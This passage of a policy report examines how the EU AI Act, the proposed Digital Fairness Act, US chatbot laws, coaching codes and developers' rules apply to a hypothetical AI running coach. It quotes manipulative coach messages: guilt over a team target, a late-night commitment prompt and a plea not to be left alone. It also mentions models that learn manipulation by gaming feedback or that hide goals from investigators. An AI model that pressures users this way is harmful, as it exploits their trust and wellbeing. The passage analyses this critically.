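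The ban on inferring emotions is narrower than it sounds. If a restaurant in Paris used Patty, it could probably count thank-yous legally, because a polite word isn't an emotion, but it could not legally judge from a worker's tone of voice whether she felt friendly. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude analyzing written text from the ban, because text isn't biometric data. A workplace coach could therefore infer from the message "I'm fine, just tired" that the writer is unhappy, as long as it didn't use her face or voice. Other rules, including data protection law, might still forbid this.

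The guidelines allow a company to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect her assessment or promotion. For example, a call handler could practise staying calm with software that alerts her when she sounds angry. This restriction is right because the same measurement can help or harm her depending on who receives it. She still has to trust her employer to keep the results separate.

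The high-risk duties would clearly cover a system like the one at Co-op Legal Services if it operated in the EU, and they would rule out secret AI feedback of the kind Tong and colleagues tested. Because of the delay, workers will wait another year for these protections. Employers already have to comply with general data protection law, under which France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for an "excessively intrusive" monitoring system, RTÉ reports.

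The Platform Work Directive goes further. It bars platforms from processing any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, so a delivery platform can't get round the rule by analysing text. An AI coach for couriers could not keep a record of who becomes anxious after a bad rating, even to send them kinder messages. That may sometimes prevent useful support, but a platform could also use such a record to identify couriers who are likely to accept badly paid jobs.

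The directive doesn't define "undue pressure", and courts have had almost no time to interpret it. A reminder that demand is high would probably be acceptable, but a countdown that threatens worse jobs for anyone who rests might not be. The protection covers only platform workers with an employment relationship, so a genuinely self-employed courier could face the same countdown without it. A driver employed directly by a pizza shop usually isn't a platform worker either, even if an app scores her driving.

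### Mara's employer message

The seventh reply was, "Your team is 12 kilometres short of this month's wellness target. Tomorrow's run would count." It may well be true, and its purpose is transparent. Mara's employer is also entitled to encourage its staff to exercise.

But Mara didn't tell the coach she was thinking about her team. She said she might skip a run, and the coach used this to promote someone else's goal. The team target counts only kilometres, so a rest day counts as a loss even if she needs it to prepare for her half marathon.

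The pressure on Mara depends partly on the size of her team. If she misses two runs of six kilometres, a team of 60 can make up the distance with 200 metres each, and nobody will connect the shortfall with her. In a team of four, everyone can guess who has stopped running, and she has to face those colleagues on Monday.

The consequences of refusing also matter. If the target earns the team a fruit basket, she can ignore it. If it affects her insurance costs or comes up in her appraisal, the message is closer to an instruction, and she can't judge it properly unless she knows that. Even if her employer imposes no penalty, she may not be sure of that, and an ambitious employee could reasonably decide that it is safer to run.

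The worst effect may be that she feels less able to answer honestly. The obvious reply to the message is that her shin hurts, but she may not want to tell that to an app her employer pays for, particularly if her job involves standing or lifting. She might run despite the injury, or make up an excuse such as dinner with friends.

The message is a mild form of pressure if the team is large, joining was voluntary, nothing depends on the result and the employer sees only the total. It becomes manipulative if the employer made the team small so that people would feel too guilty towards each other to skip a run, or if the coach brought up the target because it had learned that Mara can't bear to let people down. Even in the mild case, the coach shouldn't send the message during a conversation about whether she should rest.

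An employer that wants to help its staff run could pay for the app and ask for nothing in return. If it wants a team target, it can put the target on a separate page, count planned rest days towards it, and let people opt out without telling their manager. The coach could then answer Mara as her coach: "Your company can't see this conversation. Is something making tomorrow's run a bad idea?" It should say the first sentence only if it is true, and the employer shouldn't be able to gain access to the conversation later.

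## What laws and codes forbid

The European rules on AI at work mostly protect workers, but the EU's AI Act also has a general ban on manipulative AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers any AI coach that people use in the EU, including one they downloaded themselves. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

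The EU AI Act's ban covers manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a) and the exploitation of vulnerable people in Article 5(1)(b). In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that explain both provisions with examples, several of them close to coaching. The guidelines don't bind courts, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

### Harmful manipulation

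Article 5(1)(a) applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she wouldn't otherwise have made.
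4. The result causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition is easy to meet, and it covers businesses that use a system as well as those that supply it. If a gym chain builds a coach on another company's language model, both companies have to take the precautions within their control. The Act exempts pre-release research but not tests in real-world conditions, so a company can't defend guilt messages by calling them an experiment on its users.

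The second condition covers subliminal, deceptive and manipulative techniques. Subliminal techniques work below or beyond conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make someone easier to influence. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because these "game" training on human feedback, as happened in the experiments with simulated therapy users. It exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

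The ban can also cover influence that a person is aware of but can't control or resist. It therefore doesn't depend on the hidden-influence definition, which would have excluded open guilt trips.

For the third condition, authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. If the manipulation is tailored to one person, they can consider how that person would react instead. This matters for an AI coach that has months of data on one runner.

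The last condition excludes most everyday manipulation. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't normally count. In the Commission's example closest to Mara's coach, a well-being chatbot exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water. If the company could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer something like a heart attack, but did nothing to prevent it, the chatbot is illegal even if nobody intended the harm.

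### Age, disability and economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. It doesn't require a manipulative technique. It also doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because the Act assumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves. It still requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

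The Commission gives the example of a toy that offers children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Another example is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The ban also covers exploiting a person's economic situation, which can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt. An AI career coach might therefore break the ban if it pushed someone who had just lost her job into an expensive and worthless course.

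Loneliness doesn't count as a protected vulnerability, because the Commission says anyone can experience it. By the same reasoning, tiredness, low self-esteem and a fear of disappointing people don't count either, although these are the weaknesses a coach is most likely to discover. A company that exploits them can still break Article 5(1)(a), but an authority has to show that the company used a manipulative technique and that the user's decision was impaired. Long-term mental impairments count as disabilities, so a runner with lasting severe depression may have protection that a merely discouraged runner lacks.

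### What the ban leaves lawful

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and lets people judge it for themselves. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions, so under this description a coach may remind Mara how much she wanted to run this race. It may also bluntly tell her the truth.

Consent can also make a technique lawful. An app could use subliminal techniques to teach a language if it were open about them and users freely agreed. This somewhat supports the narrow agreement about a slightly faster virtual rival.

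A more doubtful example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as quitting smoking. The Commission concludes that it is not likely to cause significant harm, because any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the health benefit. It also says the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits". But subliminal influence is hidden by definition, and the example doesn't mention consent. A smoker who found out might reasonably feel wronged even if she never smoked again. The ban doesn't cover the harm of being secretly influenced unless some other serious harm is also likely.

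The ban treats companion apps similarly. It doesn't cover making a chatbot more humanlike to increase use, unless the chatbot otherwise manipulates people in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Most of the goodbye messages in the Harvard study would probably be lawful on this basis, since they kept people for only a minute or so.

### Two of Mara's messages

The prompt at 11.40 pm and the plea not to leave the coach alone are among the most manipulative of the seven replies. The table shows how laws and codes would probably apply to them as single messages.

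| Condition | "Tap once to commit to 6 am", sent at 11.40 pm | "Please don't leave me on my own tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met, since it exploits her tiredness and hides why it came so late | Probably met, since it invents a need and plays on her attachment |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Arguable, since she agrees when tired but can cancel in the morning | Arguable, since she may run only to avoid letting the coach down |
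| Significant harm | Not met | Not met |
| Vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) | None, unless her age or a disability is involved | None, even if she is lonely |

The prompt resembles one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a company secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The resemblance doesn't make the prompt illegal, because one tired run isn't significant harm.

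Mara could be unlucky and develop a stress fracture that keeps her from running for weeks. An authority would then have to ask whether the company could have foreseen it. The coach had no information about her shin. But suppose the company sends late prompts to a million runners, receives hundreds of reports of injuries among people who had tried to take a rest day, and changes nothing. The number of people affected counts towards the significance of the harm, and the company could no longer say it had no warning.

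The ban could also cover the plea if it were repeated. The Commission accepts that psychological harm may build up over time, and one of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. A year of pleas could contribute to harm that serious, but a single plea could not, so it stays lawful under the AI Act even though it was the hardest of the replies to excuse.

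### Enforcement and the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act more widely on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). National governments had been slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission a central contact point for enforcement.

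The first test of the new powers concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No authority appears to have fined a company for manipulation yet, so nobody knows how courts will interpret "significant harm". The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) doesn't require proof of significant harm. Lawmakers could also ban a coaching method without requiring such proof, though guilt-tripping is harder to define than an intimate image.

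Consumer law already applies without such a threshold. It forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision. The EU's top court has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision. These rules could cover a one-sided argument for buying a premium training plan. They apply less clearly to a one-sided argument for going running, which costs Mara nothing.

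On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing these rules with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would forbid traders from designing or operating online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would apply even without serious harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements, and could add techniques to a list of designs that are always illegal.

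The proposal would recognise vulnerability caused by a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgement. This would probably cover a recent bereavement, but not an ordinary late night. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. An app that replies to "good night" with an invented reason to stay could then break the law even if it sells nothing.

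The proposal would also let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Critics told the newspaper that the proposal doesn't go far enough. The Commission's preferred plan included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising doesn't. Parliament and national governments haven't yet taken positions, and the new rules would apply only a year after they entered into force. The rules cover dealings between businesses and consumers, so it is unclear how far they would protect Mara from a coach that her employer bought.

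### American laws on therapy and companion chatbots

American states have mostly regulated chatbots that act as therapists or companions rather than manipulation in general, though the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for a right not to be manipulated. The table describes five of these state laws as they stood when they took effect in 2025 or, in California's case, at the start of 2026.

| State | What the law bans or requires | Whether a "coach" escapes |
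|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for support, but AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. | Not by its name, if it offers to treat or improve mental or behavioural health |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, or claim that it can do so. | Probably, if it offers only self-help and doesn't claim to be care |
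| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies face limits on advertising through them and on selling users' health data. | Not if a reasonable person would think it can help treat or manage a mental health condition |
| California | Companion chatbots must not mislead people into thinking they are human, and companies need a procedure for suicidal users. Minors get extra protection. | Perhaps not, if it can sustain a relationship and meet social needs |
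| New York | AI companions must regularly remind users that they aren't human, and companies need a procedure for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. | Perhaps not, if it remembers users, asks unprompted about feelings and keeps up a personal dialogue |

The first three laws don't cover an AI coach that only helps with running. The Illinois law probably covers "mindset coaching" for panic attacks, because it depends on what a service is for. The boundary is less clear when a running coach starts talking about a user's depression in the third month, because the user may be getting something very like therapy even though the company hasn't offered it.

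The California and New York definitions are more likely to cover a friendly coach by accident. Mara's coach remembers their conversations, asks how she feels and talks with her every day. If it counts as a companion, New York requires it to remind her that it isn't human. It could still send the same plea, because the law doesn't restrict what a chatbot may say to keep someone talking. An early version of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

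These laws sensibly require a procedure for suicidal users, which can save lives, and bar chatbots from posing as licensed therapists. But they regulate who provides a service and what it discloses, and neither specifies which forms of encouragement are acceptable. The Illinois law may also keep useful therapy-style apps from people who would otherwise get no help, which is a real loss given the evidence from the Therabot trial.

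### The lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can also use general consumer protection law. Kentucky's case against Character.AI earlier in 2026 was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October eight more states followed, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

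Eight states are suing OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it. They say the company then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it was "coaching people to commit suicide". Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

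OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them. It cited parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. None of the eight states has proved its allegations.

The argument about agreeableness could matter for coaching. If a court accepts that a company can break consumer law by rewarding a chatbot for winning people's trust and then failing to control how it uses that trust, coaching companies will have to examine what they reward their own chatbots for. But the states could also win on much narrower grounds. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) summarises the case as one about hurting children and deceiving adults, and a court could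 find that OpenAI made false safety claims without deciding whether flattery is manipulative. The alleged harms, which include suicide and mass shootings, are also far more serious than anything likely to follow from one of Mara's seven replies.

### Rules for human coaches

Rules for human coaches deal more directly with how they treat people. The US Center for SafeSport, which investigates abuse in American Olympic and Paralympic sport, prohibits emotional misconduct. This includes repeated and excessive personal attacks that serve no useful training purpose, and ignoring or isolating an athlete for long periods. Its code focuses on the behaviour itself, so an athlete doesn't have to show that the coach intended harm or caused any. The AI Act's ban, by contrast, applies only where there is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

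The code exempts professionally accepted ways of improving skill, fitness, discipline or performance. Without some exemption, an athlete could complain about every hard session and every benching. But "accepted" refers to what the profession currently does, and controlling coaching has long been common. The evidence on burnout suggests that a widely accepted method can still be bad for athletes.

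Mara's guilt message almost certainly wouldn't break the code, since it is one mild remark. A human coach who ignored her for weeks after each missed run might break it. The code applies only to people within that part of sport, so it doesn't cover a coaching app's conduct. A team coach who used an app to send abusive messages might still be held responsible for them.

The International Coaching Federation (ICF) certifies life and career coaches and sets rules for their relationships with clients. Coaches must explain at the start what they will keep confidential and what an employer who pays for the sessions will learn. They must respect the client's right to end the coaching at any point, and must watch for signs that the client is no longer benefiting. An ICF coach who answered "I think I'd like to stop" with "But I look forward to our mornings" would break the spirit of the code, and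 probably its terms.

The ICF has also published standards for AI coaching, which adapt its expectations of human coaches to software and add requirements in areas such as privacy, security and testing. The standards are voluntary. The ICF can discipline a member or withdraw a credential, but it can't penalize a company that never sought its approval.

### Developers' own rules

Some of the strictest rules about methods come from AI companies. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users towards their own agenda by using psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. It also tells models not to flatter users or encourage emotional dependence or isolation from other people.

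Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude may change people's beliefs or actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but may not turn it against users through false urgency or emotional exploitation. When people rely on Claude, it matters under the constitution whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. A runner may be happy to let an AI coach write her training plan for years, but not to be unable to decide about a rest day without it.

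These rules would forbid most of the bad replies to Mara. The false praise and the plea clearly break them, and the guilt message probably does too. Whether the one-sided argument breaks them depends on why the coach left out the case for rest.

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. This is a reasonable way to prepare for mass manipulation, but an AI fitness coach could send guilt trips every night without coming near the threshold. The company's research on manipulative cues is more useful for everyday coaching.

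A published rule doesn't guarantee compliance. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released its flattering update in April 2025.

The rules also apply to the language model, which may be only one part of a coach. In Mara's case, a separate scheduling algorithm could learn to send the prompt at 11.40 pm. The model would receive a request to write a short, friendly reminder, and "Tap once to commit to 6 am" would not break its rules. Only the coaching company can see both the wording and the timing.

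### Methods and harms

The main rules differ in what an investigator would have to examine.

| Rule | What it examines | Manipulation it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The method and the harm | Any without serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The person's vulnerability and the harm | Use of tiredness, loneliness or low self-esteem |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | The method, in dealings with consumers | Possibly a coach that an employer supplies |
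| State therapy laws | The kind of service and the claims made for it | Pressure from an ordinary fitness coach |
| State companion laws | Disclosure and the response to a crisis | Guilt and pleas from a chatbot that admits to being AI |
| SafeSport code | The method | Anything software does, and harsh methods that the sport accepts |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | The method | Timing and rewards set outside the model |
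| Google DeepMind's framework | Potential harm on a severe scale | Everyday manipulation of individuals |

Rules about methods are easier to apply early, because an investigator can find a plea in a chat log before anyone is hurt. They work less well when a model has a hidden goal, because it can pursue that goal while mostly avoiding the cues on an investigator's checklist, as in Google DeepMind's experiment. Rules about harm could in principle catch such a coach whatever words it used, but someone would first have to connect a runner's injury to months of polite messages, each harmless on its own. An investigator would have a much better chance if they could see what the company rewarded the coach for and its records of which messages it tested and why it kept them.
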